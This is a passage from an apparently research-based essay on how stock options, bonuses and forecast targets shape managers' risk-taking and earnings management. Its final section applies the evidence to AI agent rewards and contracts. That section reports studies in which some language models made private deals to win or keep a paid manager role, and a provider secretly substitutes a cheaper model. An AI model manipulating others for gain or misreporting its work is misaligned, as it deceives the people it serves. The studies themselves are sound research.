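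Boards hadn't foreseen the discovery, so they couldn't have designed existing pay in response to it. Gormley and colleagues could therefore compare how executives with different pay reacted to the same kind of shock. They followed each firm for three years and excluded the years after a change of chief executive.

The variance of the exposed firms' share returns rose. The rise was about 50% larger where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between executives. Executives with a high vega did less to offset the new danger. They reduced debt less, built up less cash, bought fewer firms in other industries and made smaller cuts to research.

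This design addresses the problem of boards adjusting pay to risk, but the boards hadn't assigned the original pay at random. A bold executive might have negotiated for more options, and would have reacted calmly even without them. The results held when Gormley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between managers, their age, their time in the job and the firm's financial weakness.

The experiment shows that options make managers less eager to reduce risk, but it doesn't show that the bolder executives were right. Shareholders wanted less new investment after the discovery, because future lawsuits might take the returns, and they wanted the firm to pay them more of its cash instead. An executive who cut back sharply may have been doing what shareholders wanted.

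### Managers protected from takeover

Changes in takeover law show what managers do when they are freer to follow their own preferences. If a manager keeps turning down good projects, the firm's shares become cheap, and another company may buy the firm and replace her. Laws that make hostile takeovers harder weaken that threat.

Low (2009), in *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation*, studied a legal change in Delaware in the mid-1990s that gave firms more protection. Managers lowered their firms' risk by 6%, which reduced the firms' value. The drop in risk was concentrated among firms whose chief executives had a low vega. Low's 2006 working paper put the average drop at 5% and the drop at those firms at more than 10%. Options seem to have kept managers from playing safe at shareholders' expense.

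*Playing it safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2016) studied how managers reduced risk after an earlier wave of state laws, most of them from the 1980s. According to the 2014 draft, share volatility fell by about 5% after a firm gained protection, cash holdings rose by 13%, and the number of acquisitions rose by 27%. Two-thirds of the extra acquisitions took firms into new industries, where profits might hold up if the original business did badly. Many of the targets were large firms with strong cash flow.

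When a protected firm announced one of these deals, its shares did 1.2% worse than expected given the market's movement. But managers who made more acquisitions were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years. The deals were concentrated among firms with high debt and low cash flow, although a manager who wanted to run a bigger company would have found it easier to expand a firm with spare cash.

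The most important result for equity-style rewards is that firms whose managers owned an above-median stake made about 28% more diversifying acquisitions than similar unprotected firms. There was no increase where managers owned less. These deals reduced the firm's value, but owning more of it apparently gave managers a stronger reason to make them, because more of their wealth depended on the firm's survival.

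Share ownership seems to have encouraged effort as well as caution. Protected firms whose managers had small stakes tended to become less profitable, which suggests that those managers worked less hard.

Gormley and Matsa's evidence that the laws affected risk is stronger than their evidence about the role of managers' shares. They compared firms in the same industry and state that had different legal protection because they were incorporated in different states, and they checked that other laws and court rulings didn't explain the results. But managers' stakes weren't assigned at random, and managers with large stakes may differ in other ways, such as running firms they founded.

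### Evidence that options discourage risk

Lewellen (2003), in *Financing Decisions When Managers Are Risk Averse*, calculated how much a typical chief executive would mind if the firm borrowed more. In one example, chosen to show the effect of holding mostly options, the executive owns 100,000 shares and 600,000 options and has little other wealth. The share price is about 30% above the options' exercise price. If debt rises from 15% to 25% of the firm's value, the extra volatility is as bad for her as losing 4.9% of her wealth. If she held only shares with the same total value, it would be as bad as losing 1.2%.

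The result reverses for options with an exercise price above the share price, which make borrowing more attractive than shares do. This matches the two-project example, in which an option with an exercise price of 40 made the manager cautious and one with an exercise price of 100 made her bold. The typical executive in Lewellen's data held options that were well in the money, because share prices had risen since the grant.

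Lewellen then examined 1,587 large US companies between 1993 and 2001. Firms that raised money were more likely to borrow, rather than issue shares, if the calculation implied that their executives would mind debt less. A one-standard-deviation difference in that incentive corresponded to a difference of about 6 percentage points in the probability of borrowing. This part of the study relies on correlations, so other differences between the firms might explain the result. In the published version, Lewellen (2006) also states the main conclusion more narrowly, that more options increase the cost of debt to managers "for a range of empirically relevant parameters".

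Lewellen's findings and those of Shue and Townsend could both be right. Lewellen considers everything an executive holds, most of which may be old options deep in the money, while Shue and Townsend measure the effect of new options granted at the current share price. Shue and Townsend find that new grants have the largest effect on executives with few old options, as we would expect if old options make people cautious.

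Another objection is that options encourage the wrong kind of risk. *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* (Armstrong and Vashishtha, 2012) separates market-wide risk, such as exposure to a recession, from risk specific to one firm, such as a new drug that may fail. A chief executive can offset extra market-wide risk by betting against the market in her personal investments, but she can't offset the risk of her own firm's drug failing that way.

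They found that executives with a high vega ran firms with more market-wide risk but no more firm-specific risk. When these executives bought other companies, they also tended to choose targets that added market-wide risk. That should worry shareholders, because promising new projects carry mostly firm-specific risk, and investors can easily take on market-wide risk themselves.

Armstrong, Nicoletti and Zhou (2021), in *Executive stock options and systemic risk*, report a related pattern in banks. Banks whose executives had a high vega held less capital and relied more on funding that can disappear in a panic. The resulting risk appeared in recessions but not in good times.

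Carline and colleagues' results conflict with part of this, because both kinds of risk fell after firms cut options. Market-wide risk fell by 28%, compared with 19% for the remaining risk. Armstrong and Vashishtha used statistical methods to allow for pay and risk influencing each other, but had no natural experiment. Gormley and colleagues criticise those methods for assuming, among other things, that a firm's past profits and cash holdings are unrelated to its mix of risks. On this question, the accounting rule probably provides better evidence, despite its faults.

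### Shares and options compared

There is less evidence on shares than on options, because none of these experiments gave some managers more shares while keeping the rest of their pay unchanged. The acquisitions by protected managers suggest that a large stake in one firm makes a manager more cautious. Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach (2002) reach the same conclusion in *Measuring Investment Distortions when Risk-Averse Managers Decide Whether to Undertake Risky Projects*, using a model fitted to data on public firms. In the model, managers paid in equity prefer safe projects.

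The findings on delta are less consistent. Carline and colleagues found that executives with a higher delta ran safer firms, while Armstrong and Vashishtha found that they ran riskier ones. Either is possible, because owning shares rewards a manager for taking a worthwhile gamble but also means she loses money if it fails. Shares probably make managers care more about the firm's value, but they don't reliably make undiversified managers as willing to take risks as their shareholders would like.

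There is better evidence that options raise risk, at least when a firm grants them with an exercise price near the current share price to a manager who doesn't already hold many. Shue and Townsend's estimate is the most direct support, and the studies of hedging, business lines, carcinogens and takeover protection are consistent with it. Hayes and colleagues' result is the main evidence against a sizeable effect, but it depends on broad measures that may respond slowly or reflect events outside the manager's control.

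It is much less certain that the added risk benefits shareholders. Low found that managers with weaker option incentives gave up value in return for safety, as did Carline and colleagues, which suggests that some of the risk was worth taking. But nearly half of the extra volatility that Shue and Townsend measured came from debt, which an executive can increase without finding a better project.

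## What managers do when rewarded for hitting a forecast or target

Company managers publish profit forecasts and can then influence the profits they predicted. Missing a forecast can damage their reputations and lower the share price, so they benefit from making their forecasts come true even if no contract pays them for accuracy.

Suppose a manager forecast a profit of 100 and the firm is heading for 95. She can close the gap in the accounts, for example by recording a sale this year that she could have recorded next year, but next year then starts 5 behind. She can also cut 5 from the research budget. Reported profit again reaches 100, but the firm loses whatever the research would have earned. Researchers call both methods earnings management, although only the research cut changes what the firm does.

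### Changing the accounts to match the forecast

In 1999 the accounting researcher Ron Kasznik found that firms falling short of their own annual profit forecasts tended to raise reported profit through accounting choices. He expected this because a wrong forecast can lead to lawsuits and damage managers' reputations, according to *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013).

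Kasznik's evidence comes from accruals, the part of profit that reflects accounting entries rather than cash received or paid, such as a sale the customer hasn't yet paid for. Researchers estimate how large a firm's accruals should be, given its business, and treat the rest as a sign of manipulation. The estimate is rough, because a firm with disappointing sales may be left with unsold stock, which raises its accruals even if nobody has tampered with the accounts.

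Call and colleagues found that firms issuing quarterly earnings forecasts had smaller abnormal accruals, a possible sign of manipulated accounts, than similar firms that issued none. Firms that forecast regularly also had smaller abnormal accruals than those that forecast occasionally. Critics had blamed quarterly forecasts for an obsession with short-term results and argued that they pushed managers to manipulate the accounts. One likely reason for the finding is that managers who can change what analysts expect have less need to manipulate the accounts. The forecasts in the study also came out no more than 90 days before the quarter ended, when managers already knew much of the result.

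They also compared firms that issued only annual forecasts with similar firms that issued none, and found no difference in accruals. This is consistent with Kasznik, who looked at firms that fell short of their forecasts. A firm whose forecast turns out right has no gap to close, so an average over all forecasting firms can hide changes in accruals at the others.

The evidence on business decisions is mixed. Call and colleagues found fewer signs of distorted decisions at firms that issued forecasts. But a 2008 study they cite, by Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, found that firms that issued frequent forecasts invested significantly less in research and development than firms that issued occasional ones.

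### Giving up value for predictable profits

It is hard to tell from company records whether a manager cut research to meet a forecast or because the research looked unpromising. So for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed more than 400 executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 others at length.

When asked how much value their firm would give up to avoid bumpy profits, 78% of respondents at public companies said it would give up some. A small sacrifice was chosen by 52%, a moderate one by 24% and a large one by 2%. Almost all respondents (97%) preferred smooth profits even if the firm's cash flows stayed the same.

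| Reason for preferring smooth profits | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Investors see the firm as less risky | 89% |
| Analysts and investors can predict future profits more easily | 80% |
| Customers and suppliers see that the business is stable | 66% |
| Investors accept a lower return | 57% |
| Bonuses are higher | 16% |

The executives mostly saw predictability as something the stock market rewards. In the interviews, they repeated the idea that "the market hates uncertainty". Few mentioned their bonuses, though Graham and colleagues warn that it is hard to get clear answers about pay in a survey.

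Another question was similar to the two-project choice. A firm whose capital costs 12% a year finds a project that would return 16% and is no riskier than the rest of its business, so the project is worth doing. However, starting it would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. The executives said how likely their firm would be to go ahead.

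| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The chance of going ahead drops most where the project would make the firm miss the forecast. The last row surprised Graham and colleagues, because a firm that will miss by 50 cents anyway seems to have little to lose by going ahead. If managers cared only about hitting the target, that chance should have risen again. Their answers look more like responses to a penalty that grows with the size of the miss, as squared error does, although managers of a firm in that much trouble might also be wary of any new project.

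Firms that gave analysts a lot of guidance about future earnings were more willing to sacrifice value. When the project would make them miss a target they would otherwise hit, their average chance of going ahead was 56%, compared with 64% at firms that gave little guidance. They were also more likely to give up value for smoother earnings (82% compared with 72%). This is consistent with people protecting forecasts they helped to make, but firms that worry about analysts' opinions may also choose to give more guidance.

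The executives said they would rather change the business than the accounts. If the firm looked likely to miss its target, 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would alter accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions. One executive explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. The survey was done in 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so some respondents may not have wanted to admit to adjusting the accounts.

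Firms also paid directly to smooth their profits. One unexpectedly gained $400 million from selling a company, and bought financial contracts that turned the gain into $40 million of profit in each of the next ten quarters. Division heads built cushions into their budgets and earned reputations as "no surprise guys".

These managers had goals besides accuracy. Most of the interviewed executives steered analysts toward a figure below the firm's internal target, so that the firm would probably beat the analysts' forecast. But several didn't want to beat it by much, because a large surprise would raise expectations for the next quarter, and they preferred to save the excess profit for later.

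The survey has several weaknesses. Only about 10% of the executives who received it replied, and their firms were larger and more profitable than average. It measured what people said they would do, and "small" and "moderate" sacrifices have no fixed monetary value. Executives might also have repeated what they learned in business school. But people usually have a reason to hide such behaviour, so the true figure could be higher than 78%.

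Most of the executives also thought they were making the right choice, because investors punish a miss so severely. If volatile profits make it more expensive for a firm to raise money, shareholders may benefit from some of these sacrifices. The executives would be responding sensibly to investors who overvalue predictability.

### Bonuses with a floor and a cap

Kadan and Yang trace research on earnings-based pay and earnings management back to a 1985 paper by Paul Healy, which tested whether managers whose bonuses have a floor and a cap shift profits between years.

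Healy found evidence that managers use accruals to increase their bonuses. Accruals that lowered profit were more common when a firm's profit was above the cap or below the floor of its bonus plan, and accruals that raised profit were more common in between.

Two studies published in 1995 supported only part of Healy's finding. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan confirmed that managers held profits back at the cap, but found no evidence that they did so below the floor. They suspected that Healy's method had produced his result below the floor, because reported profit includes accruals and a firm with unusually low accruals is therefore more likely to end up there. Gaver, Gaver and Austin found that managers below the floor tended to raise reported profit, which looks more like smoothing than trying to maximise bonuses over several years.

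The evidence is therefore stronger for caps than for floors, and much of it is old. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that research still relies heavily on Healy's simplified predictions, even though modern plans often have curved payouts and sharp thresholds. Chief executives also respond to analysts' expectations and to their shares and options, which makes the effect of the bonus hard to isolate.

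### Options and the pressure to beat analysts

Stock options could make managers more tempted to hit a forecast, because options magnify their loss if the share price falls after a miss. *Executive equity incentives and opportunistic manager behavior* (2022) tested this using a 2005 accounting rule that led many firms to grant fewer options, comparing firms that cut option pay with two groups that didn't.

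The firms that cut option pay became 14–20% less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Before the rule, firms had reached those forecasts largely through business decisions, such as unusual asset sales and efforts to push up sales, and less by changing the accounts or talking down analysts' expectations. These findings are based on records of what firms did, and they match what the executives told Graham and colleagues.

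These firms may also have met fewer forecasts because they performed worse after the change. The evidence on asset sales and sales manipulation makes this less likely, because poor performance alone wouldn't explain that evidence. The usual objections to treating the accounting rule as an experiment still apply, including that firms replaced options with other kinds of pay.

By contrast, *Risk taking incentives and earnings management* (2020) found no link between managers' incentives to take risks and earnings management after controlling for growth opportunities and for how closely others monitored the managers. Without those controls, managers with stronger incentives to take risks seemed to manage earnings more. Fast-growing firms tend to grant more options, and their accounts also change quickly in ways that can look like manipulation. The two studies may be compatible if options mainly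 affect business decisions, which tests based on the accounts can miss.

In *The Role of Executive Risk-Taking Incentives in Voluntary Disclosure Accuracy*, Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022) found that chief executives with more vega, who gain more when the share price becomes volatile, issued more accurate and less optimistic profit forecasts. So did those with larger severance packages. A simple theory would also predict less accurate forecasts from managers with more vega, because they should take more risks, which makes profits harder to predict, and should care less about steering profits toward the forecast.

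Baginski and colleagues think the reason is candour. A manager who fears volatility may hold back good or bad news that would move the share price, which makes her forecast less accurate. Options make volatility less unpleasant, and severance pay protects her if she loses her job over bad news. Consistent with this, the link was stronger where managers faced more short-term pressure.

Managers with more vega might instead have adjusted profits to match their forecasts. Baginski and colleagues found no link between vega and abnormal accruals among the firms they studied. Their results also held when they left out firms that had probably managed earnings to meet a forecast, and when they used sales forecasts, because sales are harder to manipulate in the accounts. These checks detect changed accounts better than changed business decisions. For example, a manager could still reach a sales forecast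 by offering discounts at the end of the year.

The researchers don't claim to have shown that options cause accurate forecasts. Still, their result suggests that a manager who is comfortable with risk can forecast more accurately because she reports what she knows, even if the business becomes less predictable.

### Paying staff for accurate forecasts

Some firms pay directly for forecast accuracy. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) describes a pilot at one of the world's twenty largest drug companies, where product managers forecast monthly sales three months ahead and factories used the forecasts to plan production. The managers earned bonuses for revenue and market share but nothing for accuracy. They tended to forecast too high because a high forecast made running out of stock unlikely.

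In January 2010, one country's sales unit began rewarding product managers for forecast accuracy, measured as 100% minus the gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales. The reward was worth only about 0.7% of a manager's annual salary, because accuracy counted for 6% of variable pay, which was itself 12% of salary.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Forecasts that were too high, before | Forecasts that were too high, after |
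|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription medicines | 71.0% | 72.2% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| Consumer products | 55.2% | 62.6% | 68.6% | 55.4% |

A government price cut disrupted sales of prescription medicines in the second year, which may explain the small gain there. Managers may have responded more to their bosses' attention than to the money. The head of product management for prescription medicines said the crucial change was that managers now had to discuss their results with their boss. The pilot had no comparison group, so other changes at the company could also have contributed.

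The product managers could also influence sales, mainly through marketing campaigns. A manager could postpone a campaign if sales were heading above her forecast, or start one if they were heading below it. The measures in the table can't distinguish this from better forecasting. Accuracy rose and fewer forecasts were too high, but both would also have happened if managers had pushed sales up to meet inflated forecasts.

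The rest of the managers' pay gave them a strong reason not to hold sales back. Revenue counted for 30% of variable pay, or 3.6% of salary. Suppose both rewards rose in proportion to the result, and a campaign would raise sales from the forecast 100 to 120. The manager would gain about 0.72% of salary from the extra revenue and lose about 0.12% because her accuracy would fall to 83%. Before the change, one of the company's product managers in South America had described pushing a large campaign even though it would hurt forecast accuracy. With these weights, an accuracy reward is unlikely to make managers sell less, but it could encourage them to sell more in a weak month, which the revenue bonus also rewards.

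Scheele and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment, where they could control demand. In each round, one student played a salesperson and saw the strength of the market, which averaged 100 units. The salesperson sent a forecast to a second student, who decided how much to produce. The computer set demand by adding random variation to the market's strength. The salesperson earned a bonus for each unit sold and, in most versions, paid a penalty for each unit by which the forecast missed demand.

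| Bonus per unit sold | Penalty per unit too high | Penalty per unit too low | Average exaggeration, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | −8.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −16.7 |

University of Cologne's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* concludes that penalising forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low works best. Without penalties, students playing salespeople overstated the market by about 41 units. Equal penalties reduced this to about 4 units, but only when they were large. Smaller penalties of 6 for forecasting too high and 4 for forecasting too low brought it close to zero. To use unequal penalties, the designer must know which way forecasters want to lie. The penalties can also overcorrect: when only high forecasts were penalised, the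 students understated the market by about 17 units.

The students exaggerated less than self-interest would predict. With penalties of 6 and 4, a salesperson who cared only about money would have exaggerated by 38 units. Scheele attributes the difference to a dislike of lying and to people weighing a penalty more heavily than an equally large bonus.

The experiment shows that penalties can make forecasts more honest when forecasters want someone else to act on them. But the researchers set demand in advance using random numbers, so salespeople could not change it to match their forecasts. The experiment therefore tests whether accuracy pay reduces lying, but not whether it encourages people to interfere with results.

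### Betting on an outcome one controls

Some companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on events they can also affect, such as launch dates. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen model how much these employees will manipulate the outcome and how this affects market prices.

A larger bet gives the bettor more reason to change the outcome. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of being late, and an engineer who can secretly slow the work buys 100 contracts at 10 cents each that pay $1 if it is late. Raising the chance of a delay to 20% costs him the equivalent of $5 in effort and risk of discovery, and raising it to 30% costs him $20, because the cost grows with the square of the increase. His best choice is 20%, which makes his contracts worth $10 more on average and leaves him a profit of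 $5. With 200 contracts, he would raise the chance to 30% and make $20. If the company limited him to ten contracts, he would raise it by only one percentage point and make 5 cents.

His profit also depends on keeping the plan secret. If other traders expected him to raise the chance to 20%, they would charge 20 cents a contract. He would then make nothing on the contracts and lose the $5, so the plan wouldn't be worth carrying out. If traders didn't notice him at first, the price could still become accurate as they saw the work slowing down and bid up the contracts. The company would then have a good forecast of a delay that the market had helped to cause.

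Public prediction markets offer bets on events that a single person can decide. In October 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket were betting on which words executives of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase would use on a call with investors. At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and listed the words no one had said yet, including "blockchain" and "staking". This settled the bets without his giving anything up. He did it openly, apparently as a joke.

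Ordinary sports betting has the same weakness. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two pitchers for baseball's Cleveland Guardians with rigging individual pitches so that gamblers could win bets on them. Both pleaded not guilty. A single pitch rarely decides a game, so a player gives up much less by rigging one than by losing on purpose, and spectators are less likely to notice.

Bettors who can't change an event may try to change the record of it, as some did by threatening journalists in cases Scott Alexander mentioned. Similarly, a manager who records a sale early changes only the reported result.

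## Whether the evidence on managers applies to AI agents

Rewarding an AI agent can mean giving it a reward during training or offering the finished agent something in return for good work, such as money, computing time or points in a game. A training reward is a number that the training method uses to adjust the model, and the model never owns or spends it. Managers are in the finished agent's position, because they already want money when a firm offers them shares. A training reward helps to form the model's preferences and doesn't depend on the ones it already has.

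### Which causes of caution remain in training

Managers avoid risk because much of their wealth depends on one firm and they could lose their jobs after a bad result. A model in training has no savings or career. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward on average, so if the reward is a fixed share of the result, training favours the risky project when its average result is higher. An agent that fully learns to maximise average reward is neutral to risk in that reward.

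An agent can remain somewhat cautious if it explores too little. Suppose it tries the risky project three times and compares the average result with 100. Half the time, at most one of the three tries will succeed, and the average will be 87 or less. An agent that then gives up on the project never discovers its mistake. More exploration solves this problem, but more experience wouldn't make a manager's wealth less dependent on her firm.

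A risk-neutral agent may also be too bold for the person it works for. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish agents that copy their user's attitude to risk from off-the-shelf agents, whose attitude the developer sets or limits. They point out that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. A reward proportional to money suits a large firm with many projects, but it would teach an agent to take the risky project even for someone risking their savings.

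Risk neutrality also affects which findings about managers apply to AI agents. An option to buy at 40 made the manager cautious because it magnified her losses. An agent trained on the same payoff would get 60 from the safe project and an average of 65 from the risky one, so it would learn to choose the risky one. The evidence that old, valuable options make executives cautious therefore has little bearing on training rewards. The warning that convex pay encourages gambling applies more strongly to the agent than to managers, because the agent isn't risk-averse.

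### Floors, pass marks and the best of many attempts

Developers rarely use a plain share of the result as a reward. The next table shows the average reward under several common reward formulas. It also includes a poor gamble, with an equal chance of being worth 30 or 160 and an average of only 95.

| Reward | Safe project | Risky project | Poor gamble | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
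| The result itself | 100 | 105 | 95 | Risky project |
| The result, capped at 120 | 100 | 85 | 75 | Safe project |
| Any gain above 100, never less than zero | 0 | 30 | 30 | Either gamble |
| 1 point for reaching 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Safe project |
| 1 point for reaching 110 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either gamble |
| The best result of four attempts | 100 | 153.1 | 151.9 | Risky project |

A reward that can't fall below zero works like an option. The floor matters most when losses are large and rare. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of earning 110 and a 5% chance of losing 10,000, so it loses about 396 on average. If the reward equals the project's result but can't fall below zero, the reward averages 104.5, which is more than the safe project's reward.

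A pass mark works like a bonus target. Training favours the safe project if it passes, but favours a gamble if only a gamble can pass. Pass marks are common in training language models because many of the tasks have automatic checks that a solution either passes or fails. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal discussed below, points out that when only two rewards are possible, an agent does best by making a pass as likely as possible, whatever its attitude to risk. But developers often add other terms to the reward, and these make attitudes to risk matter again. With a penalty for long answers, for example, the agent must choose between a short answer that may fail and a longer one that probably won't.

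Keeping the best of several attempts favours options whose results vary widely. With four independent tries, the chance that the poor gamble fails every time is one in 16, so its best result averages 151.9. Favouring such options does no harm if failures have no consequences, as when an agent drafts four versions of a program and the developer discards three before anyone uses them. But if each attempt is a real product launch, all four results affect the firm, and it gets an average of 95 from each.

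Choosing between models has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model once each, five that always take the safe project and five that always take the risky one. If the developer keeps only the version with the best result, that version will be a risk-taker 97% of the time. If the developer instead discards only the version with the worst result, the discarded version will be a risk-taker 97% of the time. Discarding any version that fails embarrassingly is the closest parallel in AI development to a manager's fear of losing her job, and it should produce the same caution.

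### Losses that the agent can't bear

The owners of a limited company can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. An AI agent can have the same protection by accident. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent whose budget grows with rewards and shrinks with losses. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero, so it can never lose more than it has, and its principal may have to bear the rest of the loss.

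In their example, an AI assistant chooses how to answer a user who will end the conversation if their accumulated satisfaction runs out.

| Answer | Possible effects on satisfaction | True average | Average for an agent with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

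The moderate answer is best for the user. But with a budget of 10 and one round to go, the agent counts both −20 and −100 as −10, so it gives the extreme answer. It would prefer the moderate answer only if its budget were above 50.

A heavier penalty for the disaster wouldn't help, because the agent can lose only 10 points whether the penalty is −100 or −1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward actions that can't lead to the disaster. In this case, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9 points instead of 1. If every available action carries some risk of the disaster, changing the rewards may not be enough to prevent it.

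A long future has the opposite effect. If the agent expects 200 more rounds worth about 7 points each, a risky action with a 5% chance of forcing it to stop reduces its expected future reward by about 70 points. Asking for more detail gives up only 8 points of immediate reward, so the agent asks questions until it has built up a larger budget. In one calculation, an agent with a low budget switched away from the risky action when the number of rounds left was somewhere between 100 and 200. Once its budget is large enough, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

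These results are about ideal planners that know every probability, and the paper's main argument doesn't rest on tests of language models. They still show that a reward that doesn't explicitly favor or penalize risk can produce both faults seen in managers. An agent close to its limit with little time left gambles, like a manager below her bonus floor, while an agent with a small budget and a long future avoids risk, like a manager protecting her job.

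### Whether finished models respond to pay

Offering a trained agent a share of the result can work only if the agent acts as though the payment matters. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under each set of instructions. The models got 68.1% of the answers right when told there was no payment and 68.6% when promised $0.50 for each correct answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either.

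Belotti and colleagues never paid the models but already told them to answer as accurately as possible. They argue that a model always works as hard as its design allows. This is doubtful for models that adjust how long they reason, although the researchers set the reasoning effort to high where they could. Each task also had one right answer, so the experiment can't show whether payment would change which of two projects an agent recommends.

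*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closer to testing equity-style rewards. A model could keep a private reward of 0.35 points, or help its partner by giving up that reward and spending points to uncover a hidden hazard in the partner's task. Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded only if the model helped. Success earned 1 point, of which the model received a set share. When helping took 0.10 points, a model maximizing only its own points would help once its share exceeded 45%.

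Three of the five models in this test switched to helping close to the predicted share. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was 5 percentage points below the threshold, and always helped when it was 5 percentage points above. Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the threshold, but it helped in 46.3% of the cases where it lost points by helping. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of those cases, and Muse Spark 1.1 helped more than half the time at every share.

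All five models could identify the choice that would earn them more in at least 99.7% of cases, so those that kept helping understood the game. Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged their own loss and explained that protecting their partner mattered more. The switches are harder to interpret because the game gave each model its own payoff as an objective. A model that switched may have been following instructions rather than pursuing points it wanted.

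Fable's response to private costs also depended on the setting. It ignored them when its partner was a script, but when the partner was another model, it helped in 55.6% of cases with no fee and never with a fee of 0.40.

Payment can also encourage behaviour that nobody meant to reward. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five copies of the same model contributed to a shared fund under an elected manager, who could reward or punish the others. Each player received 20 tokens a round. When the manager earned no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus made private deals to win or keep the job. When the job paid 5 tokens a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 also made deals, and Qwen Plus's rate rose from 12 to 26 deals per 100 turns. GPT-4o made none.

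Each version of the game had only five runs, and the researchers relied partly on another language model to identify the deals. The small rise in Claude's rate, from 20.0 to 23.8, may therefore mean little. The results are more convincing for the three models that had made no deals and then began making them. A firm that wants to motivate an agent with shares would have to test that model in a setting close to the real job and watch for side effects as well as results.

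### Shares for agents or contracts with their makers

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that equity pay "cannot be readily applied" to AI agents. Shares motivate people because people want money for themselves. An AI agent may not. If a developer made it want money, it would have a reason to take more than it was owed, which is the conflict of interest that shares were supposed to resolve.

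Kolt also argues that pay often addresses the wrong problem. A disloyal chief executive knows how to serve the shareholders but prefers to serve herself, whereas a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy may lack the correct information, which a bigger reward won't supply. This is a good objection to using pay as a general remedy for AI errors. It applies less to the adviser in the launch example, which has identified the better product but still recommends the other one.

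Kolt's argument mainly concerns agents whose training is finished. A developer who uses a share of the result as a training reward doesn't need money to motivate the model, because training strengthens rewarded behaviour. The practical difficulties are then the same as for any reward, such as measuring value in a way the agent can't falsify.

Economists have nevertheless proposed paying AI agents by results. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) models an agent as maximizing its payment minus the cost of doing the work. Current pricing gives such an agent poor incentives, because charging by the amount of text rewards long-winded answers and a flat subscription rewards answers that cost little to produce. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest contracts that pay for outcomes, such as a fee for each successful hire when an agent does the recruiting.

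In one of their examples, a provider can secretly send a customer's task to a cheap model instead of a good one. The customer first checks the length of the answer, which costs nothing. If the answer is long, the contract pays the provider $0.03. If it is short, the customer pays for a closer inspection, then pays the provider $0.47 if the answer compares well with one from a strong model. In calculations using real model outputs, this contract left the customer 14% better off than the best simpler contract in the comparison.

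*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that receives a fixed share of the value of its output and secretly chooses which model to use and how much text the model may generate. Suppose a cheap model produces work worth 40 at a cost of 2, and a strong one produces work worth 80 at a cost of 10. With a 20% share, the agent earns 6 after costs from either model. Any larger share makes it choose the strong model, so the principal can keep almost 64. With the cheap model, the principal could keep at most 38, because the agent needs a share of at least 5% to cover its costs.

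They fitted their model to the performance of real language models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simple learning programs playing both roles then settled on contracts close to the predicted ones. These programs were built to maximise their earnings, so the result confirms that the contract works on agents that try to maximise their share, but it doesn't show that language models do this.

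Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen admit that their approach partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them, and that agents' responsiveness to incentives is "less clear" than people's. If their proposal is read as advice about paying providers, it is compatible with Kolt's objection, because companies do want money. The evidence on managers also applies more directly to contracts with providers. A provider with thousands of customers, like the investor with shares in a hundred firms, can accept the risk of a few bad results. A start-up that depends on one large contract has the same reason to avoid risk as a manager with all her wealth in one firm, and it may configure its agent to do so.

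### A proposal to make agents risk-averse

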